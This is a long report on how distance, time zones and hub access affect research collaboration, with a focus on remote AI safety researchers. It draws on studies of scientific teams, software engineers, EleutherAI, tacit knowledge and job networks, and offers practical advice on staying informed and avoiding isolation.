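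Of the papers by teams in one city, 28% had a positive disruption score, compared with 22% of those by teams whose members were on average more than 600 km apart. But the two groups differed in field, period, team size and experience. When Lin and colleagues controlled for these and compared papers by the same authors, the gap narrowed to 20.4% versus 19.5%, or about one fewer disruptive paper in every 110. Papers by distant teams received more citations on average in their first five years.

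Lin and colleagues also looked at who did what. They used author contribution statements from four journals, including Nature and Science, to follow 21,373 scientists who had worked in both kinds of team.

| Task | Share who took part, same-city team | Share who took part, remote team |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
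| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

Distance may make it harder to develop a vague idea together. But a team that has already chosen its question may look for a specialist in another city to run one experiment, and the specialist's narrow role then has little to do with distance. The contribution statements don't distinguish between these explanations.

Junior researchers have more reason to worry about being left out of decisions on what to study. In same-city teams, two authors had about a 34% chance of conceiving the research together, regardless of the difference in their citations. In remote teams, the chance fell from 33% for equally cited authors to 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations. Lin and colleagues note that the same-city figure may partly reflect students working with their supervisors. Still, a remote beginner who joins a well-known researcher's project should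 ask early to join discussions about what to study, because others may not think to invite them.

Frey also co-wrote *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), which reached a more hopeful conclusion. It analysed nearly 13 million teams from the same database and counted a paper as disruptive if its score was in the top 10%. From 1961 to 2020, teams spread across institutions were 2 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive work, compared with an average of roughly 10%. When the study compared the same teams before and after their members spread across institutions, the difference was 0.6 percentage points. That difference was no longer statistically significant in the 2010s, and after 2015 the distributed teams did slightly better.

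Chen and colleagues credit tools such as Zoom, Slack and Google Drive, which spread during those years. They also found a smaller penalty for teams in countries with more broadband connections, but the result was only weakly significant. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, report that the penalty holds in every period. Teams split between two universities in the same city count as remote in Chen's paper and local in Lin's. Recent papers have also had less time to collect citations, which makes their scores less reliable. The estimated effect is small enough in either case that the choice of collaborator probably matters much more than where they live.

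More recent data don't settle the question. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, examined 1.6 million arXiv preprints. The average distance between co-authors rose sharply after 2021, while first-year citations per preprint fell after 2020, even among papers unrelated to COVID-19. Venturini and colleagues suspect that researchers lost something by meeting less in person. But their main comparison is between years, so anything else that changed after 2020 could also explain the fall.

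### Coming up with ideas by video

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide who works remotely. Melanie Brucks of Columbia and Jonathan Levav of Stanford had more than 600 people work in pairs, either in person or by video. Each pair had five minutes to think of creative uses for a Frisbee or bubble wrap and then a minute to pick the best one, according to Axios' *The cost of Zoom* (2022). Pairs in the same room came up with 15 to 20% more ideas, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports. Pairs on video were at least as good at choosing among their ideas.

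Brucks and Levav found a similar gap among 1,490 engineers at a telecommunications company, where the in-person pairs' ideas were also rated more original. According to Medical Xpress (2022), they excluded the company's Polish engineers, who had met in a hotel conference room and were distracted by the coffee and cookies.

Their explanation is that staring at the screen during a video call narrows people's thinking as well as their gaze. Brucks recommends turning the camera off while generating ideas so that people can walk around. CORDIS reports that she doesn't expect the problem to fade with practice, because it also appeared among engineers doing realistic work. This is hard to reconcile with the improvement over time that Chen found, unless distributed scientists have learned to brainstorm some other way.

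The loss may matter less in research than in a five-minute exercise. If ideas came at a steady rate, a pair on video could make up a 20% gap by talking for six minutes instead of five. Researchers also have weeks to choose a question and can think about it alone between calls.

*Getting with the times*, a review of research on virtual groups, reports that people come up with more ideas by chat or email than in conversation because nobody has to wait for a turn to speak. But virtual groups tend to make worse decisions than groups in the same room. A distributed team could therefore have everyone write down ideas separately, then spend a long call deciding which to pursue.

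### Training junior colleagues

The best evidence on training comes from software engineers at a large American online retailer. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied the comments engineers wrote on each other's code before it went live. Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked from home, so only the teams that had sat together lost much contact among their members.

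Before the closure, engineers on teams that sat together got 23.9% more comments on each program than those on split teams. Afterwards, the gap was 7.1%. Emanuel and colleagues' preferred estimate, based on 1,055 engineers and 174,014 comments, is that sitting near teammates increased feedback by 18.3%, or about one and a half comments per program. Comments from people outside the team didn't change in the same way, so differences between the projects probably don't explain the result.

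Engineers who were young or new to the company lost the most. Emanuel and colleagues found no detectable effect on those who were neither. Women lost more than men, partly because they asked fewer people for feedback once remote. Engineers also asked fewer follow-up questions, which is a serious loss for a beginner who didn't understand the first answer.

Emanuel and colleagues had outside engineers rate a sample of the comments for usefulness and trained a model to rate the rest. Useful comments fell by more than the total did. After the company brought people back to the office for three days a week, engineers on teams in the same city became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those on distributed teams. Such bugs occurred in 3.5% of programs. New and younger engineers improved about twice as much as the average.

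Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates. A senior researcher may therefore get more done at home while the junior members of the team learn less. A manager who looks only at this year's papers could easily conclude that remote work does no harm.

Teams separated by a ten-minute walk exchanged no more feedback than teams spread across the country. Someone who moves to Berkeley but works in a different building from their collaborators may therefore miss much of the benefit of moving.

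Having a single teammate in another building also reduced the feedback exchanged among the engineers who still sat together, by 14.5%. Most teams held the entire meeting on Zoom if anyone was absent, which apparently weakened the conversations before and after it. Emanuel and colleagues saw a similar drop when a new hire couldn't get a desk near the team, but this evidence is weaker because it covers only 16 such teams. An employer whose staff all work in one London office could reasonably worry about this effect when hiring one person in Nairobi, but the concern doesn't apply to a distributed organisation, whose staff already work apart.

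### Meeting people outside the team

Remote workers also have less contact with people in other groups. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (Yang, Holtz and colleagues, 2021) examines the emails, messages, calendars and calls of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States during the first half of 2020. It uses data from employees who already worked from home to estimate how much of the change came from the pandemic itself.

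Working remotely reduced the share of collaboration time people spent with other groups by about 25%. People added fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones. They also spent 5% less time in meetings and calls, and sent more emails and instant messages. About half of these changes came from a person's colleagues going remote rather than the person doing so, so one employee who returns to an empty office reverses only part of them.

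Yang and colleagues measured communication, not the quality of work, and their study covered only a few months of an unusual year. But their results suggest that a distributed team can work well internally while gradually losing touch with people outside it. A remote researcher can partly prevent this by having one regular call with someone outside the project.

### Carrying out a plan

Distance does much less harm once a team has divided the work into clear parts. In the contribution statements, performing experiments was the only task that scientists did as often in remote teams as in local ones. The evidence from software companies is stronger. Song, Liu and Agarwal (2026), in *Remote Work*, followed 1,782 iPhone apps between May 2020 and June 2023 and used job advertisements to estimate when each developer began allowing remote work.

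After the change, the numbers of major releases and new features rose by 10.0% and 11.1%. The share of features copied from competitors stayed the same, so imitation alone doesn't explain the increase. The gains were larger for teams that had worked on open-source projects, where people in different places write separate parts of a program and combine them later.

Song and colleagues also found that teams grew and gained a wider range of skills after they went remote. Part of the gain may therefore come from hiring people who had been too far away to hire before, and output per person may have risen less or not at all. Remote hiring still helps an AI safety group that can't find the right specialist in London but can hire one in São Paulo.

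These results are compatible with those from the online retailer. A team can release more features this year because its senior members have fewer interruptions, while its junior members get less of the feedback that would have made them good engineers in three years.

### How well the evidence fits AI safety

None of these studies covered AI safety teams, and some apply to them better than others. The findings on engineers apply quite well to experimental work, because much of it is writing and checking code. A beginner in a remote mentored programme who gets half an hour a week with a mentor is likely to lose at least as much feedback as the junior engineers did, and has fewer other people to ask.

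The evidence on disruptive papers is harder to apply. Lin and colleagues left out conference papers, where most machine-learning research appears. Their score also undervalues some useful work. A careful replication or a better test for deception would probably score low because later authors would cite it together with the work it builds on.

On the other hand, AI safety researchers disagree more than people in a settled field do about which problems matter. A team can waste a year on a well-run experiment that answers the wrong question. If distance mainly affects the choice of problem, it could do more harm in AI safety than in a field like chemistry. Coding agents may add to this harm because they increasingly do the well-defined tasks that remote teams handle best, which leaves people with the decisions that benefit from a long conversation. But agents can also explain an error to a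 junior researcher at midnight, and the retailer's feedback data end in December 2020, before such help existed.

The studies also mainly compare teams that work in one place with similar teams that are spread out, which is not the choice most remote researchers face. Someone in Nairobi or Warsaw often has to choose between collaborators abroad and no collaborators at all, and losing 18% of a colleague's comments is a small loss compared with getting none.

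### How EleutherAI works in public

EleutherAI, a research group that formed on Discord, is an example of a productive distributed group that writes almost everything down. Its first members were mostly software engineers and hobbyists who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe their work in *EleutherAI*. The group released GPT-NeoX-20B, which was the largest publicly available English language model when it came out, as well as a dataset and a testing tool that many other researchers adopted.

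EleutherAI has no formal membership. Anyone can join the Discord server, read the discussions and offer to help. The server has a few general channels, and many active projects have their own. A project usually starts with one person running a small experiment. If others become interested, that person recruits volunteers, and once the plan is clear they can ask for time on shared processors.

The members hardly ever use video calls and hold only a few regular voice sessions, such as reading groups, so almost all discussion is in writing. People on opposite sides of the world can therefore take part without being awake at the same time. Newcomers can read everything before volunteering, which few offices allow, and can search months of messages to find out why the team abandoned a method. Phang and colleagues report that some people with little background in computer science became core contributors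 or led projects within weeks, though this is only an anecdote and probably describes the most determined newcomers.

Copying GPT-3 was also an unusually suitable first project because everyone knew what the finished product should do, and people could work on the data, training code and tests separately. EleutherAI's early success is therefore better evidence that volunteers can carry out a large plan than that they can agree on a new one. Its alignment research has followed a similar pattern. *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* favours interpretability partly because machine-learning researchers can pick it up easily, and describes projects that run in their own channels.

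Working this way led volunteers to lose interest, deliver work late or never deliver it. Their leaders eventually decided that doing research on top of a 40-hour job was "unsustainable for most contributors", The NonProfit Times reports. They set up a non-profit institute that would let more than 20 contributors work full-time. It was also easier to hire well because the institute could choose people whose work its leaders had already seen.

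Another difficulty was that many people arrived wanting to help but had no research experience, and nobody was responsible for getting them started. In August 2025, EleutherAI ran its first Summer of Open AI Research, a remote mentored programme. The organisers had no budget. They expected about 100 applications, received more than 500, and accepted 142 people. Two of the 12 projects stopped after a week, but 99 participants (70%) were still active at the end, and the programme led to at least four workshop papers. EleutherAI now runs it every year.

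Open discussion also lets other people take an idea and publish it first. EleutherAI's members responded by writing up small findings on their blog and even citing their own tweets to show that they had the idea first. They admit that this doesn't always work, but consider the loss acceptable. A remote researcher who needs a first publication to get a job may reasonably prefer a private channel until the paper is out.

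Some AI safety work shouldn't be public. A method for removing a model's safeguards, for example, could help criminals as well as researchers. EleutherAI reviews its major releases carefully, but Phang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check every message in an open chat. A group that studies dangerous abilities needs private records from the start, so it must give up some of the openness that makes EleutherAI easy to join.

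EleutherAI still works mainly through its public server. *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 active members a month and over 30 countries represented. The group's safety research now includes work on safeguards that stay in place when someone retrains an open-weight model.

### Time zones

Good written records matter most when people are never at work at the same time. The table shows how many working hours each city shares with each hub if everyone works from 9:00 to 17:00 local time in the northern winter. UTC is the standard time from which other time zones are measured.

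| City | Working hours in UTC | Hours shared with Berkeley | Hours shared with London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 17:00–01:00 | 8 | 0 |
| London | 09:00–17:00 | 0 | 8 |
| New York | 14:00–22:00 | 5 | 3 |
| São Paulo | 12:00–20:00 | 3 | 5 |
| Warsaw | 08:00–16:00 | 0 | 7 |
| Nairobi | 06:00–14:00 | 0 | 5 |
| Delhi | 03:30–11:30 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Melbourne | 22:00–06:00 | 3 | 0 |

Berkeley and London, the two main hubs, share no working hours, so a researcher in Warsaw is better placed to work with London than someone in Berkeley. In the northern winter, Melbourne and Berkeley overlap from 14:00 to 17:00 in Berkeley, which is 9:00 to noon the next day in Melbourne. Friday afternoon in Berkeley is Saturday morning in Melbourne, so the two cities share only 12 working hours a week, spread over four days. In the northern summer the daily overlap falls to one hour, because clocks go forward in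 California and back in Melbourne.

Distance appears to be a greater disadvantage when a team also spans time zones. In Lin's uncorrected figures, the share of disruptive papers was 28% for teams in one city, 24% for remote teams within a time zone and 22% for teams across time zones. Two-thirds of the fall was therefore already present in remote teams that shared a time zone, although the teams may have differed in other ways too.

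The practical problem is waiting for replies. Suppose a researcher in Warsaw sends a question to Berkeley on Monday afternoon. The answer arrives after the researcher has stopped work, so they read it on Tuesday morning. If finding a bug takes four rounds of questions and answers, they finish on Friday, whereas two people at the same desk might find it in ten minutes.

A team with one person each in Berkeley, Warsaw and Melbourne has no good meeting time. At 20:00 UTC it is noon in Berkeley, 9 p.m. in Warsaw and 7 a.m. the next day in Melbourne. At 06:00 UTC it is 10 p.m. in Berkeley, 7 a.m. in Warsaw and 5 p.m. in Melbourne. The team could switch between these times every fortnight so that the same person doesn't always lose an evening.

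The rest of the calls can be between two people:

- Berkeley and Melbourne can talk at 14:00 on Monday in Berkeley, which is 9:00 on Tuesday in Melbourne.
- Berkeley and Warsaw can talk at 8:00 in Berkeley and 17:00 in Warsaw, if each works one extra hour.
- Warsaw and Melbourne can talk at 8:00 in Warsaw and 18:00 in Melbourne, if the person in Warsaw starts an hour early and the person in Melbourne takes the call an hour after their working day ends.

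This team can also hand work from one person to the next, since at least one of the three is at work for 21 hours out of every 24. The person in Melbourne can start checking results while the person in Berkeley is still online. Work can resume in Warsaw two hours after it stops in Melbourne, and in Berkeley an hour after it stops in Warsaw. This works for testing or cleaning data, where the next step is obvious, but it works badly for an argument about what the results mean, because each person wakes up to find that the others have moved on.

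### Organising a distributed project

A new team should spend most of its shared time on the decisions that are hardest to make in writing. Before the first call, each member can write down three possible questions and, for each, the result that would make it worth publishing. The team can then discuss them for two hours and talk again the next day. If the members can afford to meet in person once, the best time is probably while they are still choosing the problem.

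After that, the team needs a one-page plan that states the question, the first experiment, who is responsible for each part and when to give up. The person building the dataset and the person writing the training code can avoid waiting for each other by agreeing on the file format on the first day and testing the code with 20 invented examples.

Handover notes prevent many of the delays caused by working across time zones. A useful note gives the exact version of the code, the location of the results, anything that looked wrong and the next step. It should also include a fallback, such as "if the accuracy is below 60%, rerun it with the smaller dataset", so that the other person can continue without waiting for an answer. Decisions belong in a separate document with the date and the reason, so that people can find out why the team dropped a model, for example, without searching the chat history.

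Junior members need more live contact than senior ones. Two half-hour calls a week are probably better than one hour-long call, since a beginner who gets stuck on Tuesday can ask for help on Thursday. The supervisor should open the code during the call and invite follow-up questions, which people stop asking when they work apart. A second reviewer also helps, especially for someone who feels awkward about asking the same busy person again.

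A team with several people in one office and one member elsewhere has to compromise. Moving every conversation online may mean the people in the office give each other less feedback, but if they keep talking without the remote member, that member won't know what they decided. The simplest solution is to let the office conversations happen but make no decision final until someone has written it down and the remote member has had a working day to object.

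## What hub researchers know that remote researchers do not

A project team can write down its decisions for remote members, but nobody writes down the other things that researchers at a hub tell each other, such as which experiments have failed or who is about to hire. People elsewhere learn these things late or never, so two people who have read the same papers may make very different choices about what to study and where to apply.

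### How the information travels

| Information | How it travels at a hub | When it reaches others |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished results | Talks, lunches and members-only chat | Usually months later, in a paper or post |
| Failed attempts | The same conversations | Often never |
| Shared drafts | Invitations to comment | On publication, without most of the comments |
| Opinions on which research is promising | Repeated arguments with colleagues | When someone writes a post or an organisation changes course |
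| Job openings | Word from a friend or former mentor | When the employer advertises, if it does |
| Funders' preferences | Conversations with grantmakers and their advisers | When the fund updates its website or announces grants |
| Reputations | Asking someone who has worked with the person | Rarely in writing |

These delays are rough guesses because nobody has measured them, but researchers have described several cases. One comes from Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that hosts more than 200 individual researchers and organisations. A visitor who worked on policy in Washington had last spent much time in the Bay Area in September 2023. They wanted to absorb how technical safety research had changed since then, but decided it would be quicker to ask on Constellation's Slack, and published the answers as *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed*.

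Most of the answers described trends that a careful reader could have found in papers, such as the growth of AI control and of tests for dangerous abilities. But one person mentioned unpublished work at Redwood Research on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Another had heard rumours of unpublished, failed experiments in scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check). A remote researcher who hadn't heard about them could easily spend three months repeating one.

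The answers also included opinions. Neel Nanda wrote that many of the best interpretability teams were working on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding meaningful patterns inside a model. He added that the tool had yet to beat simpler methods in a fair test on a real task. Someone who read only the papers would have noticed the enthusiasm more easily than the doubt. Nanda's employer, Google DeepMind, later pulled back from some of its work in this area, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

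Drafts circulate even more privately. In 2019, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, asked *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*. The AI safety drafts Dai was invited to read often drew about ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, some from people who almost never wrote in public. Many comments didn't affect the final version, so later readers couldn't see which objections the author had considered and rejected. One participant in the discussion had seen a couple of important drafts, still unpublished at the time, only after hearing about them by accident and asking for an invitation.

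Another participant defended private drafts because authors can choose their best critics and correct embarrassing mistakes before publishing. The participant mainly worried that some good critics would never get into such a network, but hoped members would notice outsiders' public comments and invite them. Someone replied that people generally don't do this.

News about jobs and people's reputations spreads through the same contacts. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a new research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to message someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". An employer who feels this way may fill a post before advertising it. The organiser of a San Francisco careers fair reported in *AI Safety Career Fair and Builders Summit SF Retrospective* that organisations were struggling to find people with industry experience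 outside the usual vetted groups, such as MATS and Constellation. Such people presumably exist but haven't worked with anyone the employers trust.

Funders' preferences can also change before applicants hear about it. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards at the end of 2022, but Bergal's account of the change appeared in 2023. Anyone who relied on that account to learn of it could have spent weeks on a proposal that no longer had much chance, while an applicant who knew a fund manager could have asked.

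### Why it stays local

Writing up research takes time, and most of the benefit goes to other people. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided to keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* argues that its researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to explain half-formed ideas to a wide audience, but admits that MIRI would get less feedback from remote scholars. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center told *Transformer* that people who expect AI to match human abilities within a couple of years have even less patience for writing papers.

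Company employees often need permission to publish. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers for anything unflattering. Researchers sometimes didn't start a project because they expected a refusal. Outsiders without access to unreleased models may be unable to rediscover a result that a company holds back.

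Some researchers keep ideas private because they could be dangerous. MIRI feared that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and thought it was very hard to tell in advance which insights would do so. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a 2022 post by an independent researcher, describes the problem this creates for outsiders. Suppose someone wants to study a little-known technique that might speed up AI development. They can't ask publicly whether anyone has tried it without drawing attention to it, and they don't know anyone they trust enough to ask privately.

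The post proposed a shared private system in which more sensitive material would be open to fewer people. Its author asked about a dozen researchers, and none was enthusiastic about running it. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research*, a 2023 post, suggested instead that AI companies let some outsiders into their internal research discussions without hiring them. But it said few academics would be likely to join, since they need to publish.

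People are also more candid in private. One participant in Dai's discussion said that comments took three to five times as long to write when he or she had to polish them for a public forum, and often weren't worth the trouble. Others didn't want readers to treat a passing thought as their employer's position. MIRI's researchers reported that they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the ideas would stay private.

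### What written instructions leave out

Some knowledge stays local even when people are willing to share it, because they can't put it into words or don't realise it matters. This is tacit knowledge, which people mostly learn by working beside someone who has it. The sociologist Harry Collins wrote the best-known study of how it spreads among scientists.

In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. It was fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to. None of the people Collins spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even with unpublished reports. The laboratories learned from each other through visits and phone calls, or by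 bringing in someone who had done it before.

Authors left some details out on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something, but never enough for others to do it. Visitors could miss details too, because some laboratories answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask went home without the crucial detail.

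In other cases the builders themselves didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and thought it had to cut them very precisely, which it couldn't do. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly into shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that conversation between the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

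For much AI research, a researcher in Warsaw can download the same code and data that the original author used, but can't learn from them why the author chose that dataset or which odd-looking result made them discard the previous version. Having the files still makes this research easier to copy than a laser. One British group built what seemed to be an exact replica of a working laser and never got it to run.

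*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) shows that personal contact also affects which results people believe. Physicists in Moscow had claimed for about 20 years that sapphire crystals vibrate for an exceptionally long time after being struck. Western laboratories couldn't get similar measurements, and some doubted the claim. In 1998, a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced the result, but the Glasgow team was now convinced that the Russians were right because it had seen how carefully they worked. The team finally got the result during another visit in 1999.

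Collins thinks that experts often don't realise what a newcomer needs to hear, and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask. Watching each other work can solve this. Most AI research happens on a screen, so a remote researcher could ask to watch someone debug an experiment by video for an hour, wrong turns included. This may teach them more than a talk of the same length about the finished result. The laser builders' phone calls also suggest that people don't always have to be in the same room.

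### Acquaintances and job openings

In 1973, the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances, or "weak ties", are an especially good source of new information, because close friends tend to know the same things. Karthik Rajkumar and four colleagues, two of whom had worked for LinkedIn, tested this idea using experiments on LinkedIn and published the results in Science in 2022. In 2015 and 2019, the site had randomly varied which people it suggested members connect with, so that some members saw more close contacts and others more distant ones. The experiments covered more than 20 million people, who formed about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs.

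Rajkumar's team counted a connection as leading to a job if one person joined the other's employer at least a year after the two had connected. They measured the strength of a tie partly by shared contacts. If two people have *D*₁ and *D*₂ connections, of which *M* are shared, the strength is:

M / (D₁ + D₂ − M − 2)

Two people with 200 connections each, 10 of them shared, therefore have a tie strength of 10/388, or about 0.026.

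When the team measured the strength of a tie by shared contacts, moderately weak ties were the most useful. The chance of a job rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten and then fell. When they measured strength by how often people exchanged messages, the weakest ties helped most. Ordinary correlations in the same data suggested the opposite, perhaps because close friends often have similar careers and would have ended up at the same employers anyway. Weak ties also led to more applications than strong ones in industries suited to remote work.

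For hearing about jobs, twenty acquaintances at different organisations may therefore be more useful to a remote researcher than one close friend in Berkeley. Ideally, these acquaintances would know some of the same researchers, as people from the same remote mentored programme might. A single new connection will rarely lead to a job. LinkedIn's members formed more than 3,000 connections for every new job, and many of those jobs would have come about without the new connections. The experiments also can't show whether the contact mentioned a vacancy, recommended the applicant or did nothing. AI safety may work differently, since many of its employers are tiny and care a lot about personal recommendations, which an acquaintance may be unable to give.

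### When universities got email

BITNET, an early computer network, gave American universities email and file exchange during the 1980s. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, used it to study what happens when long-distance communication becomes cheap. Using papers from 270 universities in seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991, they compared how often each pair of universities published together before and after both had joined.

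Joining BITNET increased collaboration by about 40% on average. The increase was 133% for pairs of one top-tier and one middle-tier university, as ranked by research funding. Only middle-tier universities published more papers overall after they joined. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let researchers specialise, for example by sending data from a well-equipped laboratory to someone elsewhere for analysis.

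But distance still mattered. Top-tier and middle-tier universities increased their collaboration several times more if they were close together, like MIT and Northeastern University in the Boston area, than if they were far apart. Many collaborators in a smaller sample had previously been at the same institution, often as professor and student. Email seems to have been most useful to people who could also meet or who already knew each other.

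Collaboration didn't rise before universities joined the network or when only one of the two had, which suggests that the network caused the increase. However, universities chose when to join, so some other change could have contributed. The increase also started from a very low base, with only about one pair in 750 publishing together in a typical year.

Later research is somewhat more encouraging for strangers who want to collaborate. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2020), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Science-Based Innovation*, found that inventors connected to universities produced more patents after BITNET arrived, mainly through new teams. These patents came from fields where people can easily write their knowledge down. Online contact may therefore work well for sharing code or a dataset, but less well for passing on a sense of which problems are worth a year's work. Adding remote researchers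 to the same Slack as people in Berkeley probably won't close the whole gap in what they know.

### Whether distance protects independent judgement

Remote researchers could benefit from not picking up some of the beliefs common at a hub, if those beliefs are wrong. Transformer argues that the field's funders and researchers live and work so close together that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Its main example is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called this interest "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some academics complained that newcomers to the subject kept reinventing existing methods.

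Transformer also quotes researchers who worry about work on scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals). They note that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and compare this with the overconfident research on ape language 50 years ago. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the article criticises the circle that pays for it. But the article reports opinions and doesn't test whether researchers elsewhere make fewer mistakes.

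MIRI's historical case for distance is that solitary or geographically isolated people often did the early work in a science, perhaps because they didn't have to keep translating new ideas into everyone else's language. But MIRI doesn't say how many isolated people got nowhere, and few historians would have written about them. MIRI is also based in Berkeley, and it planned to get the benefits of isolation by keeping its research private, which people can do anywhere.

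Better communication may narrow what researchers pay attention to. *Communication costs in science* (2024) examined universities that joined NSFNET, an early academic network. Their papers got over 10% more citations on average, but citations between disciplines fell while those within a field rose. The network may have helped specialists follow each other more closely, or they may simply have found more relevant papers.

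Hub researchers can overlook things too. Someone who gained access to a sample of private documents on AI governance found that all of them rested on the assumption that developers could make advanced AI safe at a reasonable cost. Many technical researchers doubted this, and a wider readership might have challenged it. After the Constellation answers appeared, a commenter was surprised that nobody had mentioned governments' growing concern about AI, and wondered whether this was because the centre was in the Bay Area. The person who had asked the question thought people there might well neglect policy, but pointed out that the question had been about technical research.

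Other evidence suggests that living far from a hub doesn't make people independent. Many remote researchers take the same courses, read the same forums and apply to the same funders as everyone else. Enthusiasm for interpretability spread to university departments far from Berkeley, while Hendrycks criticised it from an organisation in San Francisco. Lin and colleagues also found that same-city teams wrote slightly more disruptive papers than distributed teams, which one might not expect if working close together made people conventional. That result is only indirect evidence, because it concerns how far co-authors live from each other, not from a hub.

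A remote researcher who gets all their ideas from LessWrong may be neither independent nor well informed, because they follow the hub's fashions late and don't hear hub researchers' private doubts. People are more likely to think independently if they have another source of ideas, such as a different discipline or colleagues who don't work on AI safety. They can also write down which research they expect to succeed, and why, before asking anyone at a hub for an opinion.

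### Ways to narrow the gap

Newsletters and public job boards are good for information that someone has decided to release. Manifund's bulletin on AI safety funders, for example, covered Coefficient Giving's handover to BlueDot. The Effective Altruism opportunities board listed Constellation's *Visiting Fellow* programme, including its October 2025 deadline, its help with travel and housing, and its openness to applicants from any country. A remote researcher who checks two or three such sources every week will miss few advertised openings, but will still miss jobs that employers fill through friends. Funders also rarely announce which kinds of proposal they have lost interest in.

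Recorded talks let people see how researchers explain their work and answer questions. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, published full recordings of the *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). But for a 2025 policy conference, it promised recordings only of the on-the-record sessions. People save their frankest remarks for the other sessions and the coffee breaks, so the most useful thing a viewer can do is send the speaker a question afterwards.

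An open research log, in which someone posts short notes on what they tried each week, is one of the few ways to publicise failures. Notes take much less work than a paper, and strangers can find them through search engines. Reducing Suffering's *Why I Prefer Public Conversations* reports that more than half of the people who answered a question about how they had found Felicifia, an online philosophy forum, said they had found it through Google. However, logs have the same drawbacks as EleutherAI's open chats, so they don't suit every project. In the discussion of the private-sharing proposal, a newcomer who had just received a grant suggested, as a compromise, keeping a log in a Slack channel where a mentor could read and comment at any time.

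Shared chat servers let people ask questions that no paper answers. AISafety.com's *In-person AI safety communities* also lists online groups and notes how active each one is. One of them, AI Safety Quest, helps newcomers find people and projects. But if nobody on a server works at the main organisations, members can mostly tell each other only what they have already read, however active the server is. Before relying on a server, a newcomer could search it for a recent technical question and see who answered.

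The visitor to Constellation found an easier way to share what people at a hub know, which was to ask one question on a private Slack, get permission to quote the replies and write a short post. Somebody at each large office could do the same every three months and let contributors stay anonymous, as several did then. They should ask directly about failed experiments and abandoned ideas, because these are the hardest to learn about from elsewhere.

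A regular call with someone at a hub can give a remote researcher almost everything in the table, including reputations and doubts that people won't put in writing. Half an hour a month with an acquaintance is probably enough. Speaking to two people at different organisations is better, since it is easy to mistake one person's opinions for those of the whole field. Useful questions include "What did you stop working on recently?" and "Who else has tried this?"

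A researcher can take only so many calls, though. The most advanced British laser laboratory at first helped everyone who asked, but became less accessible as enquiries increased. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that requests for lectures and conference appearances had halted his development work for a year. A busy researcher is more likely to keep taking a monthly call if the other person also contributes something, such as a replication result or a failed experiment of their own.

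## Isolation and how remote researchers deal with it

A monthly call can keep a remote researcher informed, but on the other 20 or so working days they may not speak to anyone about their research. People usually call this isolation, a term that covers loneliness (having less company than they want), lack of feedback (having nobody to say whether the work is any good) and lack of structure (having nobody else to decide when the day starts, what to do next or when to stop). A researcher with children in a crowded flat may have plenty of company but no feedback, and sharing an office with friendly strangers wouldn't help with that.

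### How each problem appears

In a survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety, or hoped to, loneliness and lack of feedback didn't always go together. Of the 36 who answered a question about loneliness, 14 often or always felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing their careers, and another 12 sometimes did. The rates were similar for policy people (5 of 13 often lonely) and technical people (7 of 20 often or always). But technical people rated lack of good feedback as a bigger obstacle, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 1.2 for policy people. The sample is small, and more than half of the respondents had no job in the field yet, so some of the unhappiness may have come from looking for work.

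The fullest account of working without feedback is *I’m leaving AI alignment* (2020), by a researcher who spent four years trying to enter the field from Kagoshima, in southern Japan. It hardly mentions loneliness; the researcher had a family, played sports, studied Japanese and felt that people in the field had treated them well. But they found it hard to judge their own work. A program either works or doesn't, they wrote, whereas doing research "always leaves me full of doubt" about whether it is useful. Nobody corrected their plan. They tried to produce results and get hired before they had learned enough machine learning, and they kept starting from scratch because they jumped from one area to another. They stopped in 2020, after two funds rejected their applications.

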